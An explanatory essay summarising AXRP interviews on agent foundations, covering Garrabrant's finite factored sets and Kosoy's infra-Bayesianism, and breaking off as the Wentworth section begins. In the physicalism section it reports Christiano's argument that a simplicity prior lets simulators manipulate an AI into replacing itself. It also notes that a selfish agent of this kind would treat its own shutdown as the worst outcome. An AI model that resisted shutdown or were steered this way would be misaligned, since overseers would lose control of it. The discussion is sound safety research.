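# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews on agent foundations: Garrabrant, Kosoy, Wentworth and Oesterheld

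## Background, and Scott Garrabrant on finite factored sets

Agent foundations is the search for exact definitions of agents, beliefs, goals and decisions, as groundwork for making artificial intelligence safe. Its researchers doubt that anyone can judge whether a powerful machine will pursue its makers' intended aims while words like "aim" and "decision" are loosely defined. Most of the results are mathematical, and much of the discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong, where posts can be hard for newcomers to follow. Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP is an easier introduction because Filan tends to stop his guests and ask for an example.

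AXRP stands for the AI X-risk Research Podcast. An x-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Filan launched the podcast in December 2020 and publishes full transcripts. He is a computer scientist who received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2024. During the early episodes, he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He later managed research at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and assessed risks at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. His METR staff page now lists him as a former employee.

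Six *AXRP* episodes, with four theorists, deal most directly with agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy explained infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, in March 2021 and returned in April 2022 to discuss its extension to physics. Scott Garrabrant discussed finite factored sets in June 2021, and John Wentworth discussed natural abstractions in May 2022. Caspar Oesterheld spoke about cooperation between AI systems in October 2023 and again in an episode released on 18 February 2026, which was still the newest on Filan's list at the end of June 2026.

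### Agents inside their world

Standard models of an agent separate it from its environment with a sharp line, the Cartesian boundary, which only observations cross going in and only actions cross going out. A chess program more or less fits this description, but a robot in a laboratory does not, because its processor sits in the same room as everything else, an engineer can rewrite its memory, and a second robot may be running a copy of its code to predict what it will do. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and that other parts of the world can model or change.

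Garrabrant's earlier framework, Cartesian frames, treated the world as a function of two choices, the agent's and the environment's. He came to dislike how much this assumed, in particular that one could freely vary either choice while holding the other fixed. Finite factored sets grew out of his attempt to say what that freedom is.

Newcomb's problem shows why embedding matters for decisions. A very reliable predictor, Omega, lets a player take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. In the usual version, Omega has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both. Whatever Omega put in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet players who take only the opaque box generally leave with $1 million, while those who take both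 generally leave with $1,000. This is puzzling because the choice seems to influence something that has already happened. Kosoy's theory has its own treatment of the case.

Causal graphs describe influence. In the version that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, variables are points, arrows run from cause to effect, and no path of arrows may return to its start. Suppose that rain makes a road wet and that a wet road makes cars skid. Someone who already knows the road is wet learns nothing more about skidding from hearing that it rained. Rain and skidding are then conditionally independent given the state of the road. Pearl's achievement, and the part of his work that Garrabrant admires, was to reason in the opposite direction, from independence to arrows. From a table of which variables are independent given which others, one can often work out some of the arrows, and so learn from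 statistics alone which variables come before others.

### Copies and loops

In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan began by asking why Pearl's work needed any addition. Garrabrant, a combinatorialist by training who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that Pearl's graphs don't handle abstraction well. He uses "abstraction" to mean a coarser version of a variable, as "is it freezing?" is a coarser version of the exact temperature. (Wentworth uses the word for the information about a thing that still matters far away.) Pairs of a variable and its coarser version arise wherever there are agents, because an agent's model of what will happen is roughly a coarse version of what does happen.

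Filan gave the example of thinking about a move while playing Go. If his forecast is a function of what will actually happen, an arrow runs from the outcome to the forecast. Another runs from the forecast to the move, since he makes the move because of the forecast, and a third runs from the move to the outcome. The arrows form a loop, which isn't allowed in Pearl's graphs.

Garrabrant replied that the arrow between outcome and forecast points the wrong way. In his framework, a coarse description is never later than a finer description of the same thing, so any arrow between the two should run from the forecast to the outcome, which removes the loop. He had spent years on loops of this kind and thought that many of them come from confusing a variable with a coarse copy of itself.

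Filan was not sure the description fitted, because guesses can be wrong, which means a player's model is not strictly a function of reality. Garrabrant accepted this, but said that determinism is common in high-level models (two calculators given the same sum will almost always agree). He added that determinism might not be his real disagreement with Pearl. His real disagreement is that he thinks a variable is nothing more than its information content.

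For example, suppose X′ is an exact copy of X, and Y depends on them. Once someone knows either X or X′, learning the other tells them nothing more about Y. A graph whose only arrow into Y comes from X explains why X′ adds nothing to X, and a graph whose only arrow into Y comes from X′ explains why X adds nothing to X′, but no graph explains both. Garrabrant thinks it makes no sense to ask which of the two Y is "looking at", and that a theory that forces us to ask is mistaken somewhere.

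Garrabrant was less troubled by Newcomb's problem than one might expect. If Omega predicts perfectly, a single fact, what the player does, feeds into both how the boxes are filled and what the player chooses. That fact comes early in logical time and late in physical time, which is why the case feels like a loop. Real loops arise when the player can also simulate Omega and see a forecast of his own action. Such a forecast has to leave something out, because it is part of the computation it describes and the player could act to falsify it. For these cases, Garrabrant wants a coarse version and a fine version of the same thing, at different times.

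### Partitions, factors and time

The construction starts from a finite set S of ways the world could be. A partition of S divides it into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together make up S. One can think of a partition as a question. For example, if S is the set of 32 five-bit strings, the question "What is the first bit?" divides it into two parts of sixteen.

A factorization B of S is a set of non-trivial partitions such that every way of choosing one part from each picks out exactly one element of S. The five questions "what is the first bit?", "what is the second bit?" and so on form a factorization of the 32 strings, because any combination of answers is possible and identifies exactly one string. The pair (S, B) is a finite factored set, and the members of B are its factors. The factors determine every other property of a string, such as whether its first two bits match.

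The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values settle the answer to X. For example, the history of whether the first two bits match consists of those two bits. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor, so whether the first two bits match is orthogonal to whether the last two match. X is no later than Y if h(Y) contains every factor in h(X), and strictly earlier if h(Y) also contains other factors. The first bit is strictly earlier than whether the first two bits match. Garrabrant's promise about Go follows because any factors that settle a fine description also settle a coarser version of it, so the coarser one cannot be later.

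When Filan asked how to model a sequence of events, Garrabrant said to think of factors as independent sources of randomness, which makes them different from the nodes in Pearl's graphs. If Y depends partly on X, there is one factor for whatever goes into X and another for the extra randomness that goes into Y.

To test for conditional orthogonality, Garrabrant first merges as few factors as he can until the fact being conditioned on restricts each remaining factor separately. He then checks whether the partitions are orthogonal in what is left. A table in his slides lists this as the counterpart of d-separation, Pearl's test for reading conditional independence off a graph. LessWrong's index of posts, *Finite Factored Sets*, includes two worked examples of conditional orthogonality by Filan, from the two weeks after the episode.

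What ties all this to data is the fundamental theorem. Consider only probability distributions in which the factors are independent of one another. Garrabrant, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), proved that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution and for all parts x, y and z,

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

The equation is the ordinary definition of conditional independence, multiplied out to avoid dividing by zero. Anyone with enough data can check for independence, even though histories can't be observed directly.

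### Grue

Garrabrant's most persuasive example for the theory is a puzzle about concepts. A symbol is either 0 or 1, and either blue or green. The symbol is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grue together describe the symbol as completely as number and colour do, so the puzzle is why colour is the better concept.

Let number and colour be independent, with a probability of 0.3 for a one and 0.2 for blue.

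| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.14, not grue | 0.56, grue |
| One | 0.06, grue | 0.24, not grue |

A zero is grue with probability 0.8 and a one with probability 0.2, so grue depends on number. It also depends on colour, since a blue symbol is grue with probability 0.3 and a green one with probability 0.7. Of the three pairs, only number and colour are independent, and if that independence reflects the underlying structure, their histories, h(number) and h(colour), have no factors in common. Number can be worked out from colour and grue, so every factor in h(number) lies in h(colour) or h(grue). None lies in h(colour), so all of them lie in h(grue). The same reasoning puts h(colour) inside h(grue). Neither history is empty, since neither number nor colour is certain in advance, so h(grue) is strictly larger than each. Number and colour are therefore both strictly earlier than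 grue, which makes grue the derived concept.

Conditioning also gives a sensible result here. Among grue symbols, number determines colour, so the two should not be orthogonal once we condition on grue. Garrabrant's procedure gives this result because it requires merging the two factors before conditioning, which leaves number and colour sharing a factor.

The argument fails if blue and green are equally likely. Zeros and ones are then both grue with probability 0.5, so number is independent of grue as well as of colour, and swapping colour and grue leaves the probabilities unchanged. An observer who took both independences for orthogonality would conclude that h(number) shares nothing with h(colour) or h(grue). But h(number) has to lie within the two combined, so it would be empty, and number would be certain, which it is not. Filan had asked how anyone could know that a distribution has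 the structure the theorem needs. Garrabrant's answer was to treat every independence as orthogonality and see whether a contradiction turns up. One does in this case, so the failure can be detected.

The inference assumes what Garrabrant calls general position, meaning that variables are never independent by numerical coincidence. He told Filan that neither his framework nor Pearl's allows for rational probabilities that simply occur. Filan thought the problem was worse, because a computer can output only countably many of the uncountably many numbers, so a theory restricted to general position seems to exclude every probability a computer could assign.

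This claim is too strong as stated. A computer can easily output 0.3 and 0.2, and neither causes an accident. With two yes-or-no factors, one half is the only value strictly between 0 and 1 that causes one. In larger finite cases, accidents occur at the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations, and there are always fractions that solve none of them. The computable numbers and the accidental ones both make up a negligible share of the real numbers, but they are different sets.

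But a reasoner with no grounds for preferring blue to green will naturally give each a probability of one half, so the bad values are the ones such a reasoner would choose. Garrabrant did not dispute Filan's objection. He suggested adding a group of symmetries to the factored set. For instance, a rule that the bits of a string can swap places would force them to have identical distributions. He warned that the fundamental theorem would not carry over unchanged, and the grue case confirms this. If blue and green can swap, number is independent of grue in every permitted distribution, even though the two share a factor.

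### What the theory is for

Probabilities like those in the table come from many repetitions, and Filan asked what to do when a situation cannot be repeated, such as one's own life. Garrabrant conceded that inferring time from data makes most sense for a trial one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times", and that the same is true of Pearl's approach. For embedded agency, he hopes to use factored sets for modelling instead. Wherever researchers now draw a graph of an agent and its surroundings, they might use a factored set and gain room for coarser versions of the agent. He did not expect to work with probability much. This answers the objection, but it also means that the theorem, the framework's most solid result, is little help with the use he cares about most.

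Garrabrant's strongest argument that his work matters for safety used grue. Someone inspecting a neural network may be confused because the individual neurons are like grue, scrambled versions of the concepts the network actually uses, and a theory of primitive concepts might unscramble them. Filan replied that finding good concepts is related to finding the concepts a system uses, but is a different problem. Garrabrant didn't really resolve this objection. He said that a computation might have an objectively preferred set of factors, but this would help only if the network's own concepts coincide with them. Filan did share the dissatisfaction behind the idea. He found existing methods for picking out meaningful combinations of neurons somewhat hacky, since they are chosen because they give decent results rather than for theoretical reasons. Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics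 to networks directly, and offered it as a proof of concept.

A second application, myopia, was less convincing. Garrabrant described it as building an AI system that optimises for what is near and does not look far ahead, and said he wanted a better notion of time before he could say what that means. Filan asked why he couldn't use physical time, so that a myopic system would be one that cares about the next ten seconds and nothing later. Garrabrant answered that nobody can look at a system and tell whether it is optimising for that. This is true, but it is a problem with reading a machine's goals and does not undermine Filan's definition. Garrabrant partly conceded this, saying that the thought he had been trying to recall was about counterfactuals and where the agent's boundary lies.

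The framework doesn't define agents, but it does define sub-agents. C is a sub-agent of D if C is orthogonal to the world given D, as when a member of a team affects outsiders only through the team's official output. Garrabrant pointed out that the definition still holds if the sub-agent and the world are swapped. Filan called that "kind of strange" and asked whether some restriction on what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant saw no good reason to want one, since he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He also said that he felt more confused about how to define agents than he had before he came up with factored sets. He had previously described agency as time travel, in which the future acts on the past through someone's plans, and a better theory of time leaves less room for time travel. He vaguely hoped that conditioning on different facts would produce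 different orderings in time, and that agents would be the places where those orderings conflict.

Filan also missed having pictures. He had said so during Garrabrant's talk, in a chat recorded in the transcript *Finite Factored Sets*, and pointed out that other theories of time are geometric. In the interview, Garrabrant attributed the lack of pictures to his refusal to start from a chosen list of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give a graph of ten points, but they also give 1,024 possible worlds. Those worlds can be partitioned in an enormous number of ways, and every partition counts as a variable. A drawing of the factors alone would be dull, a row of points with no arrows. Garrabrant admitted that he still pictured graphs when working out some examples, which he took for a bad sign, though not a very bad one in such a new theory.

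Garrabrant had worked out much of a version of finite factored sets in category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, and agreed that it would probably be pretty. He presented the work in terms of sets because he trusted his taste in category theory less, and because readers need almost no background to follow sets. He also wanted to show off a combinatorial surprise. The number of factorizations of a set with n elements forms a sequence that was missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which then held some 300,000 others, and he took this as fairly objective evidence that he had found something new.

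### Infinite sets

Garrabrant explained the restriction to finite sets with the example of infinite strings of bits, with one factor for each bit. He considered two questions, whether the string is all zeros and whether it is all ones. If the bits are independent and the all-zeros string has positive probability, the probability that a bit is zero must approach one for later bits, so the all-ones string has probability zero. At least one of the two strings therefore has probability zero in every permitted distribution. An event of probability zero is independent of everything, so the two questions are always independent. But each question depends on every bit, so they should not be orthogonal, and the fundamental theorem fails.

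Histories can also fail to exist. Whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many ones can be determined from the bits after the tenth, after the millionth, or after any other position. No bit belongs to all of these tails, so no smallest set of factors determines the answer.

Others soon took up the problem. *Countably Factored Spaces*, a September 2021 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, announced an extension to countably many factors for a class of well-behaved spaces. Matthias Mayer sought a more general result, and in *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces*, a November 2023 post, he proved the theorem for finitely many factors, each of which may take infinitely many values. He could not extend the proof to infinitely many factors, because distributions that make them independent can assign probability zero to different events. For example, an infinite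 sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero of being all zeros, but that probability can be substantial if the coins are increasingly biased towards zero. He therefore had no way to define a history that ignores exceptions of probability zero.

Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), which he presented on LessWrong in July 2025, gets round this by fixing one reference distribution at the start. A distribution then counts only if it keeps the factors independent and gives probability zero to whatever the reference gives probability zero. With this restriction, the theorem holds for any number of factors. Garrabrant's strings are no longer a problem, because whatever the reference, at least one of the two has probability zero under every distribution that counts. The question about that string has a practically certain answer and so an empty history, which means it should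 be orthogonal to everything. The question about finitely many ones also has an empty history, because with independent bits its answer is always certain one way or the other. The paper leaves open the case Garrabrant described, in which all the distributions that keep the factors independent count at once.

The paper also extends the grue inference to structural causal models, the systems of equations behind Pearl's graphs, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some noise. As Mayer explained in a comment, any such model in which the independence of number and colour is structural, rather than a numerical coincidence, must have number as an ancestor of grue.

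## Vanessa Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism and its physicalist extension

Vanessa Kosoy studies how an agent can learn about a world that is too complicated for it to describe. When she first appeared on AXRP, in March 2021, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had come to AI safety from software engineering. She had developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, also known as Diffractor, who later extended Garrabrant's theorem to countably many factors.

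A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list, then shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. If the true description of the world is on the list, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens. If the list leaves the truth out, a situation called non-realizability, Bayesian theory offers no general guarantee. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to Kosoy's work, gives the example of a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed bias. The coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of two thirds, just before eight tails in a row. After those it favours tails, and sixteen heads follow. Its estimate never settles, and each stretch of bad predictions is longer than the last.

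Kosoy thinks any real-world agent is in this position. Its hypotheses must be simpler than the agent itself so that it can compute with them, but the world contains the agent and perhaps cleverer ones. For example, a player that Omega can simulate cannot also simulate Omega.

A commenter on the 2025 introduction objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it cannot compute. Suppose the rule gives the size of either the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other or the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell which rule it is by asking about one network in which every point is linked to every other. A reply granted the point but called such cases contrived. Nobody is likely to write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

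### Sets of probabilities

In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that the agent does not describe with a single probability. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. It still assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. Economists already used such sets, under the name "imprecise probability", and Kosoy's main innovation was connecting them to the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

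In her simplest example, the probability of some event lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth $0.30, its value in the worst case. A ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen is worth $0.55. Someone who holds both tickets is certain to receive $1, so the pair is worth $0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. This is because the worst case for the first ticket is a probability of 0.3 and the worst case for the second is 0.45, and the probability can't be both. Under a single distribution, the values of bets always add up. Kosoy finds it more elegant to drop the sets of distributions and define a belief as a rule for valuing bets, one that may value a combination above the sum of its parts.

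In both episodes, Filan asked why one should not average over the set, which would lead back to a single distribution and ordinary Bayesian learning. Kosoy's example was an infinite sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits are all zero and the odd-numbered ones follow no pattern that any agent could compute. The right hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability one to the even bits being zero, which leaves the odd bits open. An average over that set is one distribution, so it includes definite predictions about the odd bits too. In 2021, Kosoy answered that every distribution an agent can work with is fairly simple, so a Bayesian has a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and that this belief is false.

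Kosoy answered in 2022 that mistakes about the odd bits can ruin what the agent learns about the even bits. Filan had suggested an agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are 1s. This alone would not cause the failure she described, because if every hypothesis treats the odd bits as fair flips, those bits don't favour any hypothesis, and the agent can still learn the even bits.

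The failure can occur only when the hypotheses differ in their predictions for both the even and the odd bits. Suppose that 90% of the even bits are zeros and a third of the odd bits are ones. Hypothesis A gives the right probabilities for the even bits but gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being a one, while hypothesis B gives every bit a 50% chance. The even bits are evidence for A, but the odd bits are stronger evidence for B, and on average each pair of bits multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.7. The agent becomes nearly certain of B and predicts the even bits no better than chance. A hypothesis about the even bits alone would have avoided this.

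Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption of realizability without removing it, since the real world still has to lie inside one of the sets. If it does, the agent can expect at least the worst-case utility for that set. Planning for the worst case makes sense against an opponent. In an example from the 2025 introduction, Omega, who can predict the player's answers, asks one of two yes-or-no questions. The player may decline to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. The correct answer to each question is equally likely to be yes or no, so a Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice of question is independent of his answers expects to gain five cents a round. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian whose set includes every way Omega might choose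 the question declines to bet.

### Predictors

Kosoy gives Omega the same freedom in her treatment of Newcomb's problem. The agent's hypothesis allows Omega to make any prediction, but adds that the agent receives infinite utility if an action ever shows a prediction to be false. This addition never conflicts with experience, because Omega is never wrong.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
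|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right, and takes one box. Kosoy had introduced the infinite utility as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then noticed that an empty set of distributions has the same effect, since the minimum over an empty set is infinite. An empty set is also a natural way to represent an impossible event. Filan said that the infinite utility had seemed "kind of a hack" to him and that the empty set was more natural.

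Filan also pointed out that evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news, takes one box too. Kosoy replied that it fails on other problems. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in the same series as the 2025 introduction, works through one of her examples, XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying would mean there are no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. Owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse, as the infra-Bayesian agent does, lose $10,000.

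Counterfactual mugging is harder. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1 million only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay has an expected gain of $499,950, and one that would refuse gains nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying seems a pure loss, and both evidential and causal decision theory recommend refusing. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that would have been best to choose before any observation, which here means paying. Kosoy, who treats functional decision theory as another name for UDT, said that nobody had defined it with full mathematical precision before infra-Bayesianism.

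The simplest way to update a set of distributions is to update each member, but this makes the agent refuse to pay. After heads, the agent no longer considers the tails branch, so at worst it loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. It therefore abandons the policy it would have chosen in advance.

Kosoy and Appel's fix attaches two numbers to each distribution. The first is a multiplier equal to the probability, at the start, of the present branch, which is one half here. The second is a constant equal to the expected utility from branches that did not happen. After heads, the constant is $500,000 for distributions in which Omega predicted payment and zero for those in which it predicted refusal. Paying is now worth −$50 (half of −$100) plus $500,000, or $499,950, while refusing is still worth nothing, so the agent pays. Kosoy acknowledged in 2022 that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler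 had already described an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an implementation that plans with such distributions and their constants.

Oddly, how the agent updates under this rule depends on what it would have done in other branches. Filan asked whether someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism at forty should consider the worst case from birth or from the conversion. Kosoy hadn't considered the question, but her instinct was that the person should choose as though they had been an infra-Bayesian since birth and had for some reason behaved differently.

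### Transparent boxes

Filan then raised a case that Kosoy and Appel had described as a challenge. In transparent Newcomb's problem, the player sees into both boxes before choosing. Omega puts $1 million in box B if it predicts that the player, on seeing B full, would take only B. Suppose the player would do so, but Omega predicts otherwise and leaves B empty. The player takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Because the player never faces a full box, nothing tests the false prediction, and the infinite utility never arrives. The worst case is $1,000 whatever the player would do with a full box, so the theory gives no reason to take only B.

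Kosoy replied that the theory works for problems that meet a condition she calls pseudo-causality, which means that what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. She suggested reading this as a standard of fairness. Every decision theory needs such a standard, since one can always invent a problem that punishes agents for following that theory. She thought hers might be good enough but wasn't sure.

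A small change to the problem makes it fair in this sense. Suppose Omega leaves B empty only if it predicts that the player, on seeing B empty, would take both boxes. A player who resolves to take only B when it is empty would falsify any prediction that led to an empty box, so the worst case is a full box. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* shows that the best policy is to make that resolution and take both boxes when B is full, which yields $1,001,000.

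Adding random noise fixes the original version. Suppose B is full 1% of the time whatever Omega predicts. If a player would take only B on seeing it full, and Omega predicts otherwise, there is now at least a 1% chance that the player's choice will prove Omega wrong, and 1% of an infinite utility is still infinite. This player's worst case is therefore a correct prediction and $1 million, while a player who always takes both boxes gets an average of $11,000 in the worst case.

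Kosoy added that the agent can supply the noise itself by occasionally acting at random, as learning algorithms often do to explore. Filan did not see how this would help, because a random slip comes after Omega has already left the box empty. She explained that, in the agent's model, Omega predicts the intended action, a biased coin occasionally reverses that action, and the result decides whether the box is full. The box can then be full even when Omega predicts that the agent intends to take both. Filan accepted that this would work, but Kosoy called the fix a little hacky because she knew of no deep philosophical reason for it. The alternative, giving impossible situations infinitesimal probabilities, made the mathematics much more complicated.

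### The promised regret bounds

In 2021, Kosoy expected her first paper on the theory to prove regret bounds in a simple setting such as bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose rewards the agent discovers by trying them. In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a set of distributions, and in every round an adversary picks one of them to generate the outcome. Let V* be the best worst-case expected reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

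R(T) = T · V* − expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If regret is proportional to √T, for example, playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the shortfall per round to a tenth.

The first of these results came three years later in Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which proved bounds for a class of problems in which outcomes depend on the arms in a roughly linear way. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) tightened those bounds and added one for reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. One of its examples is a household robot that can learn fixed probabilities for its own movements and for inanimate objects, but only a set of possibilities for how people will behave. However, the paper's algorithm would be too slow for all but small problems.

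In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, published in October, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a fast algorithm achieves regret of about √T, which is nearly the best possible. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no fast algorithm. In a simpler version of their method, with regret of about T^(2/3), the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case within that region for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic at first and becomes more cautious only when the evidence requires it. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner never discovers that freedom, but this does not increase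 its regret.

These results fulfil the promise of 2021 in a narrow setting. They compare the learner with the worst-case value V*, which is a modest standard when conditions are better than the worst case. Appel and Kosoy chose it because the usual standard, the best action in hindsight, can make regret grow exponentially with episode length. Both later papers also exclude the empty sets that Kosoy uses to represent false predictions.

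### Physics without a privileged observer

Kosoy returned in April 2022, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, to discuss naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about the world without assuming a Cartesian boundary. Infra-Bayesianism alone keeps the boundary, because its hypotheses are about actions going out and observations coming in. The laws of physics instead describe things such as quantum fields, so the agent needs further rules to translate those into the pixels of its camera. These bridge rules, as Kosoy calls them, may be far more complicated than the laws themselves, which is a problem for an agent that uses Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses.

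In her example of what goes wrong, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black. The agent might then consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because describing that particular camera and towel in terms of fundamental physics would take an enormous amount of detail. But "all pixels black" is a very short description of an observation, so for an agent that thinks in terms of its observations, the hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics.

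Kosoy was more worried by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that simplicity priors are malign. In this argument, intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws want to influence ours. They simulate our AI and record its observations somewhere easy to describe, such as their equivalent of electron spins. The hypothesis that the AI is in their simulation then needs much simpler bridge rules than the true hypothesis does. If it is 100 bits shorter, a simplicity prior makes it 2^100 times as likely. Filan asked why these beings count as attackers if they are simulating the same things that really happen. Kosoy answered that once the AI believes it is in the simulation, the beings control what it expects next. They can make it expect a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with a program they chose, and by the time the prediction fails, the AI has already replaced itself.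 She admitted that the argument sounds absurd, but found it more convincing the more she thought about it.

Her solution is to use hypotheses that describe the world from no particular point of view. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the late 2021 post by Kosoy and Appel that introduced the theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical history of the universe and the outputs of all the programs under consideration. The two are connected. For example, someone who runs a program on a reliable computer without knowing its output is uncertain about both the output and the number that will appear on the screen, but knows that they will match.

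The bridge transform uses these connections to work out which programs the universe runs. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, it compares how the universe would look in each case. The universe runs the program if the two cases would look completely different, and there is no reason to think it does if they would look the same. For example, if a screen shows the output half the time and is otherwise blank, and nothing else depends on the program, the two cases overlap by half and the program runs with a probability of at least one half.

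An agent that knows its own source code can use this to find itself. To decide whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the universe would look different if its program, given a red room as input, output "raise the left hand" rather than "raise the right hand". If so, the universe contains the agent looking at a red room.

Someone might also run the agent's program with false memories. Kosoy said that an agent that took responsibility for such copies could never trust its memory enough to learn, so the agent counts only copies whose whole sequence of past observations and actions the universe has also run. Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the sequence. Neither would, because the sequence only has to resume where it left off.

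### Copies, simulations and monotonicity

Filan pointed out that if all that matters is whether the universe runs a program, it makes no difference how many times it does so. A universe with ten copies of someone having the same experiences is then no more likely to be that person's universe than one with a single copy. Kosoy agreed, and doubted that the number of copies even has a definite meaning. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear how to count two servers side by side, or one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

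Another consequence is that the agent treats a simulation as the real thing. Its preferences are about which programs run and what they output, so an agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run a physics program that contains many paperclips. Filan asked whether the agent could prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, or the reverse. Kosoy said it more or less could not. She suggested that some people would object to this and others would find it liberating, since they could stop worrying about whether they live in a simulation.

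Kosoy was most troubled by one consequence, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy man enjoying life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. The agent cannot want the first to run and the second not to, because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs. An agent that plans for the worst therefore assumes that any program it dislikes is running, and nothing it does can change that assumption. Filan called the principle counterintuitive, and Kosoy had already described it as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

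Kosoy and Appel also noted that a selfish agent of this kind must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome, which matters for safety because it would be harder to get the agent to accept being shut down. They considered several responses, including accepting the principle, but thought it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists.

The monotonicity principle had an attractive use in an interpretation of quantum mechanics that Kosoy had sketched. In it, every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual probabilities, but there is Knightian uncertainty about the correlations between these values. Under the principle, the worst case is the one in which the universe runs as few programs as possible, and she believed this would reproduce the standard predictions without many worlds. When Filan asked about locality, she said her account gave it up, though she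 thought it remained compatible with special relativity. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later developed the idea with examples and theorems.

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren presented a version without the monotonicity principle and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. This version keeps only the bridge transform results that involve no more computation than the physics requires, so an agent can conclude that a program is not running and count that as good. Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar move in 2021 as a "cheap way to escape monotonicity" and expected it to interfere with learning.

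Ogren gives an example of this drawback. An agent that knows nothing about how a program relates to physics becomes certain that they are unconnected. If it then learns the program's output, it concludes that the universe runs the program, which it had previously ruled out. Nobody can yet say how much this harms learning, because there is no theory of learning for physicalist agents. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not proved any regret bounds for them, and three years later Ogren called the missing theory the biggest hole in the framework.

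## John Wentworth on natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asks which ordinary concepts, such as trees and water bottles, very different kinds of agents would share. He came to the field from problems in biology and economics, and he explained his work to Filan in May 2022 in the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

### Bacteria and markets

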